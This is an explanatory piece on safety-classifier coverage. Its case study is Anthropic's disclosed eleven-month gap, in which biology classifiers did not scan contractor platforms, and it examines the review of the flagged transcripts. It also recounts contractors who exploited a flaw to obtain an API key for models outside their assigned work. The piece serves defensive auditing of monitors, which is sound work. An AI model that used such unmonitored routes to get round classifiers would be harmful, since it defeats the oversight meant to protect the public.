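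All these checks assume that the classifier receives the traffic. *Coverage* is the share of traffic that a layer examines. A team can measure it by comparing the number of exchanges the classifier scored with the number the model served. It should do this separately for every route to the model, including staff tools, contractors' platforms and test accounts. The team can also set the system to block a particular harmless test message, send that message through each route every day, and confirm that the system blocks it and records the flag.

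### 133 million exchanges without the biology classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not cover any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

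According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for.

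The cause was one setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no flag reached a reviewer. Anthropic could later find harmful conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

A shared switch puts a limit on what extra layers can achieve. Suppose it is off for 1% of attacks, and each layer misses 20% of the rest independently. With $k$ layers, the share of attacks that get through is

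$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.2^{k}$$

Two layers let through about 5% and three let through about 1.8%, but adding more layers cannot bring this below 1%. This is an extreme case of the correlated errors described earlier, because every layer behind the switch fails on the same traffic. Attackers who discover the unprotected route will use it on purpose, so its share of attacks can be much larger than its share of ordinary traffic.

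If the setting had turned off only blocking, the classifiers would have kept logging flags, and a reviewer could have noticed that harmful requests were being answered. A provider should therefore control blocking and logging separately, give every exemption an owner and an expiry date, and raise an alarm when a route serves exchanges that no classifier has scored.

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

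| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations might have been dual-use. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

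That conclusion is plausible, but the review had weaknesses. Sonnet 5 screened what people wrote, so it worked like a request classifier and could have missed requests whose harm showed only in the answers. The red-teaming transcripts also deserved more attention, because an attacker's harmful requests would have looked like part of the work. Anthropic writes that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

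The 30 transcripts were a random sample, so the rule of three applies. Finding nothing clearly concerning in them is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%, or some 35 of the 378. Staff could have read all 378 in a few days.

Another failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, with no blocking biology classifiers in place. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

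Anthropic was also slow to notice that its cybersecurity exercises had mistakenly given Claude internet access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company discovered this only through a large review of past runs, prompted by events at OpenAI. These failures all occurred in systems that served staff, contractors or tests, where a company may be less likely to look for misuse than in systems that serve ordinary customers.

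Anthropic did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February while the contractor gap was still open. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. It disclosed the failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps in their own systems.
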